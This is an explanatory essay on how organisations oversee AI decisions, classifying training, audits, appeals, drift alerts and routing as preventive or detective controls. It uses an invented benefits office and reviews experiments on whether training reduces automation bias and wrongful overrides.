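# Preventive and detective human oversight of AI decisions in organisations

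## What preventive and detective controls are, and how the terms apply to AI

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people or to influence the decisions their staff make. Public agencies use it to assess benefit claims, hospitals to read scans, employers to sort job applications and banks to approve credit. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor such a system and step in when it goes wrong. Much of this work falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the provider that supplies it.

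Organisations that deploy AI rely on two kinds of safeguard, which auditors call preventive and detective controls. Preventive controls prepare people in advance, mainly through training, to notice errors before they do damage. Detective controls check afterwards, mainly through audits, whether the system performs as intended. The terms apply to AI only once it is clear what a given control should prevent or detect, which is difficult to define for AI.

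### Human oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one person actively monitoring the system at work, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. That paper covers only real-time oversight, when a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. The EDPS took a broader view in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026), which treats oversight as a set of measures for limiting bad effects on individuals both during and after a system's operation. These include staff training, appeals, sampling of decision logs and independent audits.

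*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, describes human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight is effective, in this framework, if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's definition, as reported by the German science news service idw, requires an overseer who is "systematically prepared" for the task, which would exclude an untrained clerk with an override button.

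Every version includes monitoring and intervention, and an arrangement that lacks either is oversight in name only. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, which left about 40% of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

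People with full authority can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS concludes that where staff accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated, even if a person formally approves the decision.

### Internal control

Internal control covers far more than software. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually known as the Green Book. The Green Book defines internal control as a process that an organisation's oversight body, managers and staff carry out to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will achieve its objectives. GAO adds that the assurance is never absolute, because people make mistakes, managers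 override controls and employees sometimes collude.

GAO's definition matches, almost phrase for phrase, one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) that the Center for Audit Quality quotes (CAQ, 2019). COSO is a private body sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. GAO adapted the principles of COSO's *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* for government use. Lamb (2026) reports that COSO has since extended the framework to generative AI.

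Internal control is made up of individual controls, such as an approval, a password or a monthly reconciliation of two sets of books. Paragraph 10.10 of the Green Book divides them into preventive and detective controls, which differ mainly in timing. A preventive control "is designed to avoid an unintended event or result before it occurs". A detective control should discover such an event after it has occurred, in time to correct it. An agency that verifies a claimant's identity and eligibility before paying is using a preventive control. If it reviews payments a few months later and recovers the overpayments, the review is a detective control. GAO wants managers to consider preventive controls first, but expects most organisations to need a mix.

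A detective control by definition includes correcting the problems it finds, so an audit does not control a problem if nobody reads the report. GAO says the value of such a control depends on how promptly corrective action follows. It recognises that an organisation can deal with the event itself, for instance by reversing a wrong decision, or fix the weakness in the process that let the event happen.

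GAO also separates controls from monitoring. Staff who reconcile an inventory and follow up each discrepancy are performing a control, while a manager who later inspects the paperwork to see whether they did it properly is monitoring that control. The distinction is partly a matter of judgement, as GAO concedes for supervisory reviews. A performance audit of AI decisions, which checks a deployed system's results over many cases against a stated standard, can easily serve as both. It is a detective control in the strict sense when it finds particular wrong decisions for the organisation to reverse, and closer to monitoring when it shows that the people who should have stopped those decisions are missing too many.

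### Training and audit under the old labels

Matt Kelly, who writes the compliance blog Radical Compliance, applied these terms to human oversight of software in *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, a 2025 commentary on the EDPS paper. Organisations have historically audited an IT system's performance at set intervals, which Kelly classes as a detective control. They have also trained employees to use the system properly and installed technical barriers against tampering, which Kelly classes as preventive controls. Kelly suggests that live review, in which a person checks an individual AI output before it takes effect and can change or stop it, may be a hybrid of the two.

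Like Kelly, GAO classes training as a preventive control, listing it first among its examples. The auditors at Rochester Institute of Technology also class employee training as preventive in *The Quaestor*, a newsletter for the university's staff. They reason that employees who understand how their department operates make fewer errors.

That reason does not apply when a person oversees an AI system. In a university accounts office, the person who receives the training is also the person who would otherwise have made the mistake. A caseworker who checks an AI system's recommendations does not make the system's mistakes, so training the caseworker will not make the system err less often. GAO regards automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error, but in human oversight of AI the machine makes the errors and the control is a person who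 can also make them.

Training can stop the error from becoming a harmful decision by making people better at noticing it, which sounds more like detection than prevention. The same overlap seems to appear in the Green Book, which lists fraud awareness training as a preventive control, even though GAO explains elsewhere that such training helps staff to *detect* potential fraud.

### An invented benefits office

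A worked example makes the difficulty easier to see. The office and all its figures are invented. Each month it takes 10,000 decisions on benefit claims with the help of an AI system, which recommends granting or refusing each one. Of these outputs 2% are wrong, so the system makes 200 errors a month. A caseworker reviews every recommendation before it takes effect. The reviewers' catch rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that they correct, is 60%. They therefore put right 120 of the 200 errors, and 80 wrong decisions go out to claimants. (For simplicity, suppose that no reviewer ever replaces a correct output with a wrong decision. Real reviewers do, and auditors have to count those wrongful overrides too.)

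Training the caseworkers doesn't change the number of wrong outputs the AI produces, which stays at 200 a month. If the training works, it raises the share of those errors that caseworkers catch, currently 60%. A catch rate of 80% would let through 40 wrong decisions a month instead of 80. The office could also get down to 40 with a better model that errs in only 1% of cases. That model would produce 100 wrong outputs a month, and reviewers at the old catch rate would stop 60 of them. Only the better model prevents any errors by the AI.

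Somebody might want to prevent at least four events here. First, the system produces a wrong output. Second, the office turns it into a wrong decision. Third, the decision causes harm. A family goes without money it should have had, or someone is paid in error and later told to pay it back. Fourth, if nobody finds the cause, the same harm happens to other people next month. At 80 wrong decisions a month, the office sends out 960 a year.

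Whether a measure is preventive or detective depends on which of these events is meant. The caseworker's check is detective for wrong outputs, because it finds them after they occur, but preventive for wrong decisions, because it stops them from being made. An annual audit comes too late to prevent any of the year's 960 wrong decisions, so it is detective for all of them. If it leads the office to repair the fault, it is also preventive for the following year's wrong decisions.

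The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, defines preventive and detective controls in its internal control auditing standard, *AS 2201*, by reference to two events: an error or fraud, and the misstatement it could cause in the published accounts. A detective control finds an error that has already happened. If it does so before the accounts are published, it also prevents the misstatement. These definitions don't cause confusion because accountants agree on what the two events are. There is no such agreement yet for AI decisions, and one person may use "error" to mean a bad output while another uses it to mean a bad decision.

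Aviation safety analysts use bow-tie diagrams, which show one central event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Controls on the left stop the central event from happening. Controls on the right make the consequences less likely or less severe once it has happened; the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Recovery controls* gives a car's anti-lock brakes as an example. The Authority's *Top events* treats the choice of central event as open to revision, and advises analysts to consider moving the event further left or right if the diagram misses the risk of greatest interest. In the benefits office, the same caseworker's check goes on the right of the diagram if the central event is "wrong output" but on the left if it is "wrong decision".

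For most deployers, the wrong decision is probably the sensible event to choose, because it is the first event in the chain that the deployer itself causes and the last before a claimant feels the effect. With that choice, Kelly's labels of training as preventive and periodic audit as detective are correct. Someone who cares mainly about the quality of the model, or about the damage to claimants, could reasonably choose a different event and label both differently.

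### Four harder cases

GAO warns that the same activity can often be either a preventive or a detective control, depending on when and how an organisation carries it out. Four measures common in AI deployments are examples of this.

Testing before deployment is the easiest of them. Suppose the office runs the system on a few thousand old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. The test is detective in the narrowest sense, because it finds wrong outputs after the system has produced them, but no claimant's income depends on those outputs. The test is also preventive for every event in the live chain, but only if the office then has the fault repaired or declines to buy the system, so that the corresponding errors never happen in live use.

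Another common measure sends doubtful cases to a person. An office that cannot review all 10,000 claims might have caseworkers decide only those on which the system's confidence is low. Similarly, the EDPS describes a welfare system that hands over a claim when the applicant's income records conflict with the declared income. This routing is a preventive control on wrong decisions. For wrong outputs, it is preventive if the system withholds its recommendation, but detective if the system shows the recommendation with a warning, because the wrong output has already occurred. How many wrong decisions the routing prevents depends on the system's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right, because it does not send high-confidence errors to a caseworker. The EDPS also points out that a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed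 unless its designers have built in a mechanism for passing the case to a person.

An appeal comes later still, when the office has refused the claim, the claimant has objected, and an official looks at the file again. It is a detective control over the wrong decision, because the claimant identifies the error after it has been made. Whether it also prevents harm depends on timing. If existing payments continue until the appeal is over, a successful appeal may prevent the harm altogether, but a claimant who has already missed three months' rent can only receive a remedy. An appeal does not prevent repeated harm unless somebody asks why the system went wrong and has the cause repaired. Appeals also reveal few errors in the claimant's favour, since few people will contest a payment that they should not have received. A deployer that relied on appeals to learn about its errors would therefore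 see mostly wrongful refusals, and only those where the claimant had the time and confidence to object.

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, caused by changes in the data, the model or its setting. For example, a new rule on housing costs can make last year's patterns a poor guide to this year's claims. An automatic alert compares recent results with a baseline and notifies someone when the difference exceeds a set limit. Some of the extra wrong decisions have gone out by the time the alert detects the drift, and it does not identify them. The alert is a weak detective control for those decisions, because someone would have to search for them separately before reversing them. It is also a preventive control for later decisions, provided that whoever receives it can pause the system or get it repaired.

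### Control and oversight, and the layers of oversight

Two other schemes capture things that a distinction based on timing leaves out. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight. Control means technical and operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as programmed limits or a person who must approve each output. Oversight either comes after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it works through detection, remedy and incentives. Usage varies between texts. The EDPS would call a caseworker's live review the central case of human oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would generally call it control.

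This distinction does not quite match the one between preventive and detective controls, because Manheim and Homewood also recognise preventative oversight. They include in it anomaly alerts and red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system before release to find its weaknesses, and they class appeals as remedial oversight. They insist that preventative oversight ultimately requires control, because finding a weakness or raising an alarm prevents a failure only if somebody can then act on the system. The timing test does not account for this, since a drift alert that arrives in time looks preventive under that test even if nobody in the office has the authority to switch the system off.

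The scheme also covers incentives. Liability and public reporting of accidents come after the harm, but Manheim and Homewood value them partly because they press managers to reduce risks beforehand. GAO similarly observes that a good chance of detection deters people from attempting fraud. With AI, the prospect of an audit may well influence the managers who decide how much reviewing time to pay for, though it will not make an eligibility model more accurate.

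Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that their boundary between control and oversight is not sharp. They describe an automated production line whose output a human inspector checks. The inspector is performing oversight if the line and the inspector are treated as separate, because the inspector rejects faulty products after the machinery has made them. If the two are treated as one system, the inspector is a human in the loop, which is control. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management and ask that the organisation state clearly how the supervision works and what it is for. Deciding where the system ends is much the same problem as the earlier one of deciding which event to name.

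Gaube and colleagues sort oversight by the level at which people work, and argue for at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a person stops or corrects individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people review results over many cases and change the system, the task or the organisation around it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a designer who watches for drift and eventually retrains the model. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. One person can work in more than one layer. A radiologist who corrects a report and also passes on a pattern of similar mistakes does real-time work and part of the systemic work.

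This adds a distinction between reviewing one case and reviewing many, which does not depend on timing. Suppose that most of the benefits office's 80 wrong decisions concern people with irregular earnings. A caseworker who sees one such file at a time may find each refusal defensible for years. Only someone who compares hundreds of files can see the pattern, and that person needs different data and different powers from the caseworker's. To use the layers, an organisation also has to write down who does what. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their planning template on a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the two people formally designated to oversee it.

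The table compares the schemes, treating the wrong decision as the event. Several entries in the last column follow from the definitions of the layers rather than from examples in the framework.

| Measure | Preventive or detective | Class in Manheim and Homewood | Nearest layer in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of reviewers | Preventive | An enabler of human control | Systemic, when it responds to observed failures |
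| Testing before deployment | Preventive | Active, preventative oversight | None of the three fits well |
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | Preventive | Control or oversight, depending on how the system is drawn | Real-time |
| Appeal | Detective | Remedial oversight | Compliance or systemic, once the office pools its appeals |
| Drift alert | Detective for past decisions, preventive for later ones | Passive, preventative oversight | Systemic |
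| Periodic performance audit | Detective | After-the-fact oversight | Systemic |

Training differs from the other entries. Manheim and Homewood list it with attention, sound incentives and a usable interface as something human control needs in order to work, rather than as a method of control. That seems more accurate, because a programmed limit or an eligibility check acts on a case directly, whereas training acts only through a reviewer who later sees a wrong output and has enough time to examine it.

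## Training people to catch AI errors

A benefits office could give its caseworkers at least four kinds of training. General AI literacy covers how AI systems work and where they tend to fail. Warnings about automation bias address reviewers' own tendency to agree with a machine. System-specific instruction explains how the office's own eligibility model goes wrong, for example by misreading irregular earnings. In practice sessions, caseworkers handle claims that the model got wrong and try to find the mistakes. All four may be called "training", but each affects reviewers differently, so good results for one are poor evidence that another works.

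Training can change how much people check an AI's advice, how often they follow it when it is wrong, or both. Researchers do not always measure the two together, and people who check diligently can still follow wrong advice.

### General AI literacy

Literacy courses are based on the idea that people trust AI output partly because they misunderstand what produces it. A caseworker who learns that a language model works by predicting likely text has a reason to doubt a fluent answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example that users are often unaware that the explanations models attach to their answers can be inconsistent or unfaithful, a misconception that literacy teaching could correct. One course can serve for many systems, so it costs the organisation little, but reviewers need enough subject knowledge to turn a general doubt into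 a specific correction.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested very short training on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Each student then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with an answer recommended by ChatGPT that the student could accept or reject. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

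Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, against 55.9% in the control group, but in a sample this small that difference could easily be due to chance. The effect on correct recommendations was clearer. Students who had read the text rejected 36.8% of them, against 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Both groups took about a minute and a half over each initial decision, so the text seems to have made students more willing to reject recommendations without making them check more, as far as decision time can show that.

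Students who rejected wrong advice also usually failed to find the right answer. Across both groups, students faced 144 wrong recommendations. They accepted 75, rejected 47 but chose another wrong answer, and rejected 22 and solved the puzzle. The catch rate was therefore about 15%, although students rejected nearly half of the wrong advice. A caseworker who can only grant or refuse has an easier job, because overturning a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. A reviewer who rejects a wrong diagnosis or sum of money still has to work out the correct one.

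Literacy teaching had better results in earlier experiments. Puppart and Aru cite one by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which a five-minute text made people less likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to neglect good advice. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a real language model differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that pupils managed their use of a language model better in a science task after a workshop. However, the study compared groups formed by class timetables in one school, so differences in science ability could account for some of the benefit.

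A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether training helps people catch AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

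Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

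The trial cannot show whether 20 hours of AI literacy training works, because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The trial does show that people can still follow wrong AI advice often enough to damage their work after far more training than most employers are likely to pay for.

### Discernment and suspicion

The Estonian students who had read the literacy text were more suspicious of the recommendations in general, but no better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. Their rejection rate was about 14 percentage points higher for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, compared with a gap of 25 points in the control group.

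Suspicion does far more damage in an office where the AI system is usually right than in an experiment where half the advice is wrong. In the invented benefits office, reviewers corrected 120 of the system's 200 monthly errors and left its 9,800 correct outputs alone. If they also wrongly overrode 5% of those correct outputs, they would add 490 wrong decisions to the 80 errors they missed, for a total of 570. Accepting every recommendation would result in 200 wrong decisions.

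The wrongful override rate at which review stops being worthwhile is easy to derive. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. Review removes *c* × *e* errors per output and adds *w* × (1 − *e*). It reduces the total only if

*w* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

For the office, this is 120 divided by 9,800, or about 1.2%. Even reviewers who caught every error would do net harm if they overrode more than about 2% of the correct outputs.

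| Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 60% | 0% | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| 60% | 1.2% | 120 | about 120 | about 200 |
| 60% | 5% | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 160 | 49 | 89 |
| 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 530 |

The same calculation applies to the effect of a course. There are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so each extra percentage point on the catch rate saves two decisions a month, while each extra point on the wrongful override rate spoils 98. A course that lifts the catch rate from 60% to 80%, which would be an excellent result, saves 40 decisions a month. A rise of about 0.4 points in the wrongful override rate would cancel that gain, and a trainer who measured only the catch rate would not notice.

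This calculation treats all wrong decisions as equally harmful, which they seldom are. But even if each error that reviewers catch would have done four times as much harm as each one they introduce, the 120 corrections would count as 480 against 490 wrongful overrides, leaving the office slightly worse off. What a suspicious reviewer does next matters more. Asking the claimant for a payslip takes time, but reviewers add errors at this rate only if they reverse recommendations because of doubt alone.

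### Warnings about automation bias

Warning reviewers that people tend to defer to machines may lead them to stop and look at other evidence before accepting a recommendation. This helps only if other evidence exists, and if reviewers have access to it and trust it more than the machine.

Psychologists studied such warnings in aviation long before language models. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 144 students, some alone and some in crews of two, flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They kept it on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events that needed a response, and six times it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. All the students knew that the aid could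 err and that the other instruments were always right.

Skitka compared three sets of instructions. Some students were told they *could* verify the aid's directives, and others that they *must*. A third group also had to verify, but first heard an explanation of automation bias, covering how people over-rely on such aids, which two kinds of error result and how to avoid them. Students told they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, or 64%. Students required to verify, but given no explanation, followed 3.31, which Skitka counts as no reduction. Students who heard the explanation followed 2.59, or 43%, significantly fewer than either other group.

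Nothing else Skitka tried affected the errors students made when directives were wrong. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive, but they did no better than the rest, and having a second crew member did not help either. The explanation of automation bias did not reduce the errors students made when the aid failed to announce an event. They missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), a journal article on crews and solo performers, reports the same split between the two types of error.

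A likely reason is that a person can check a wrong directive, but nothing prompts them to check when the system omits something. A caseworker who has heard about automation bias might look twice at a recommendation to refuse, but the warning won't help them notice an allowance that the system should have raised.

In Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), participants classified images with the help of mock AI advice whose quality dropped during part of the experiment. Some received instructions to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice, while others received neutral instructions. The call for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318's summary, *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

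The two findings are compatible because the participants had different ways to check their doubts. Skitka's students could consult a gauge that was always right, so they ran almost no risk of wrongly overriding the system. The people classifying images had to rely on their own reading of the image. Skitka's successful instruction was also more specific than a request to be sceptical, as it described particular errors and how to avoid them. Neither difference has been tested directly here, but both suggest that a warning will help most where people can consult a decisive second source. In a benefits office, such a source might exist for a date of birth but not for a judgement about whether two people live as a couple.

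### How a particular system fails

Training on a particular system teaches reviewers which kinds of cases it most often gets wrong, which general AI literacy does not. Suppose that 1,000 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims involve irregular earnings, and that these account for 120 of the 200 wrong outputs. The system then errs on 12% of those claims and on fewer than 1% of the others. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in both groups, they could wrongly override up to 8.2% of the correct outputs on irregular earnings before they introduced more errors than they corrected. For the remaining claims, the limit is about 0.5%. A caseworker who knows this can question outputs on irregular earnings more readily, and should need strong evidence to override the others.

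Someone has to know how a system fails before anyone can teach staff to catch its errors. That knowledge has to come from tests or audits of the system as the office uses it, and an update to the model can make the training wrong. A vendor's accuracy figure is a poor substitute for these checks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* questions how useful it is for an ordinary user to know that a model scores 85% on a standard benchmark, and proposes plain reports on the behaviour to expect. Without such reports, people wrongly guess what a system can do from the tasks they have seen it do well.

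There is little direct evidence on telling people where an AI's errors cluster, despite the strong arithmetical case for it. The closest result that Puppart and Aru cite is from Chiang and Yin (2021), who gave people a short text saying that the AI performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before. The text significantly reduced their reliance on wrong advice, though it described where errors cluster only in fairly general terms.

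*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides indirect support. It reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians who already had AI training. Each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The signals are a decision aid rather than a form of training, and the trial tested them as a package, so the benchmark figure may have contributed little. Still, the gain means that physicians with AI training could benefit from information about *which* recommendations to doubt.

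Knowing where a system fails is of little use to someone who cannot recognise the right answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public recruited online made teaching decisions with AI labels. When the label was wrong, tutors also answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. Expertise helped somewhat, but the tutors' error rate was still very high for people working in their own field.

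Experience made a bigger difference among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The groups performed almost equally well with correct suggestions, so an employer who observed them only when the AI was right could not have told which group would do better when it was wrong.

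### Practice on cases where the system is wrong

Practice lets people experience the system failing instead of only being told that it can. The training needs realistic failures and feedback on what people missed. It also seems to need examples of every kind of failure that matters, because what people learn from one kind carries over surprisingly little to others.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by themselves, then learned to use the aid on another day. All of them were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During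 this training, the aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two faults out of ten for the other, and the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit so that the students would notice the misses.

In the test that followed, the students supervised for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with missed alarms. Practice also led students to check more when the aid reported no problem. Those who had practised called up information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

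Three faults later the aid missed another one, and the difference between the groups had almost gone. The fault was overlooked by 22.2% of the warned group and, as before, 18.2% of the practised group. The warned students had learned from their own mistake, which practice had let the other group make before it counted. An overlooked fault in a spacecraft simulation soon shows up on the instruments. Caseworkers in a benefits office get much less feedback, since a claimant who has wrongly lost money may not complain. Without feedback from outside, caseworkers could stay in the position of the warned students before the tenth fault for as long as they hold the job.

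In the final fault, the aid raised the alarm properly but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of all participants carried out the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch only for missed alarms. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more while the aid was silent.

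Here too, some people checked the aid's advice and still followed it when it was wrong. Students who recognised the false diagnosis had earlier looked at an average of 89% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Checking therefore helped, but a fifth of those who made the wrong repair had first called up every reading that proved the aid wrong. Training that only increases the amount of checking would not have prevented their mistake.

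Feedback matters partly because people cannot tell for themselves whether AI has helped or misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then a case in which they ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 less so. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy did not change, but their ratings gave no sign that they could tell good influence from bad. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so the lecture's effect is unknown. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers go through the case with students afterwards, which seems right, since the 26 would otherwise not know that their rankings had become less accurate.

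Some employers have begun to run exercises of this kind. A column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes exercises in which loan officers receive a misleading risk recommendation, clinicians face a false alert and personnel managers get a biased shortlist. Participants have to identify the problem, justify their intervention and record their reasoning. The column names no employers and gives no results. In Business Today, a partner at KPMG India recommends that organisations build libraries of past cases with errors inserted, so that reviewers can practise safely, and have people review cases alongside the AI. Short exercises will not solve another problem raised in the same column. Credit analysts and claims specialists used to acquire their judgement in junior jobs, which are often the first that firms automate.

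The experiments suggest how to design such an exercise. The benefits office could give each caseworker 40 old claims, ten of them with wrong recommendations, and reveal the correct decision after each one. The ten should include both wrong refusals and wrong awards, along with a few cases where the system overlooked something, given how little carried over from one kind of failure to another in the life-support experiments. The other 30 matter just as much. If every recommendation in the exercise were wrong, caseworkers could get full marks by rejecting everything, and would have practised suspicion. Even the mixed set contains far more errors than real work, where 40 claims would on average include fewer than one. The trainer therefore has to tell people the real rate before they go back to their desks. (Inserting errors into live work to measure staff is a separate practice with separate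 problems.)

### Are training memos theatre?

An article on the legal publishing site Mondaq dismisses memos that tell people to "review carefully" as theatre. It argues that automation bias is a predictable response to real reliability, rather than a failing "that better training can overcome". When a system is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any one output feels irrational, and colleagues come to see the doubter as a source of friction. The article instead recommends changing the process, such as by adding random manual checks outside the normal queue, audits that look for right answers reached for wrong reasons, and agreed procedures for stopping the system.

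The article is probably right about memos. Skitka's instruction that students *must* verify is as close as an experiment gets to a memo, and it produced no significant improvement. The reminder on every directive had no effect. The article also understates its point about reliability. If the benefits office's system were right 99.7% of the time, it would make 30 errors a month, and reviewers with a 60% catch rate would stop 18 of them. But if they wrongly overrode just 0.18% of the correct outputs, they would introduce about as many errors as they stopped. A general habit of doubt is therefore a bad policy with a system that accurate.

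The evidence gives less support to the wider claim that training cannot overcome automation bias. Explaining the bias and its typical errors to Skitka's students cut the share of wrong directives they followed from 64% to 43%. Practice cut the share of students who overlooked the first missed alarm from 80% to 18%. Neither method overcame the bias, and the benefits of practice did not carry over to false diagnoses, which is a serious limit, but a memo achieves nothing comparable. The article's main example is the loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots, according to the article, lacked "the practiced habit" of trusting their own judgement over the machine's, and training is meant to build such habits.

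However, the students in these experiments had no backlog to clear and no supervisor who might be displeased. Practice can give caseworkers the habit of checking, but they also need time to check the AI's decisions and the authority to disagree with them, which practice cannot provide.

### How long the benefit lasts

None of these experiments showed a benefit lasting longer than two days. Puppart and Aru's students did the puzzles right after reading the text, and Skitka's took the test right after the instructions and a five-minute practice run. Bahner and colleagues tested participants on the day of the practice, over 100 minutes. The longest gap was two days, between the workshop and the science task in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, which leaves retention and transfer to new tasks for later work. The study of the physicians' 20-hour course had no untrained group, so it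 cannot show whether the course helped or for how long.

A study of a related skill gives some reason for pessimism. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether items were true, with and without a chatbot that corrected their mistakes. They were much more accurate with the chatbot, but their accuracy on items they judged alone afterwards declined steadily over the four weeks. Participants were spotting misinformation with an AI's help, which is a different task from spotting the AI's own errors, and the study was not designed to train them. Still, a month of repeated corrections did not build a skill they could use alone.

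Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report a more hopeful result in *Misuse of automation*. They varied how long people worked with a reliable aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. Experiencing failures affected operators more than the length of reliable use did. A single failure can therefore affect operators afterwards, but at present a deployer can find out whether the effect would last through six months of correct recommendations only by retesting its own reviewers.

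## Overconfidence in the system and in oneself

People check less when they feel sure, so misplaced certainty can undo good training. An AI system may present a wrong answer as nearly certain, and reviewers may overestimate how often the system is right or how well they can catch its errors.

The invented benefits office could have all three problems at once. Its system marks a wrongful refusal as 97% certain. The caseworkers think the system errs on one claim in a thousand, but it errs on one in fifty. They also think they catch nine errors in ten, but they catch six. As a result, 80 wrong decisions a month go out to claimants, instead of the 20 that would go out if the caseworkers did catch nine in ten.

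Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Training caseworkers will not change the figure the system prints beside its answer, so somebody has to change the system or how the office uses that figure. Telling caseworkers the real error rate might correct their belief about the system, but those who accept that rate can still assume they would notice the errors. Probably only a record of the errors they have missed will persuade them otherwise.

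### Stated confidence and real accuracy

Counting correct outputs shows how well a system is calibrated. If the office's system marks 100 outputs as 90% certain and 75 of them are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points, so it is overconfident at that confidence level.

This gap does the most damage when an office sends caseworkers only the outputs below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 85%, none of these 100 outputs reaches a caseworker. The manager expects about 10 wrong decisions among them and gets 25. Training caseworkers better would not help, because they never see these cases. Raising the threshold to 95% would send them all 100 outputs, and if they caught 60% of the errors, they would stop 15 of the 25. But the office has to discover the gap first, and its caseworkers cannot report it because they see only the outputs below the threshold.

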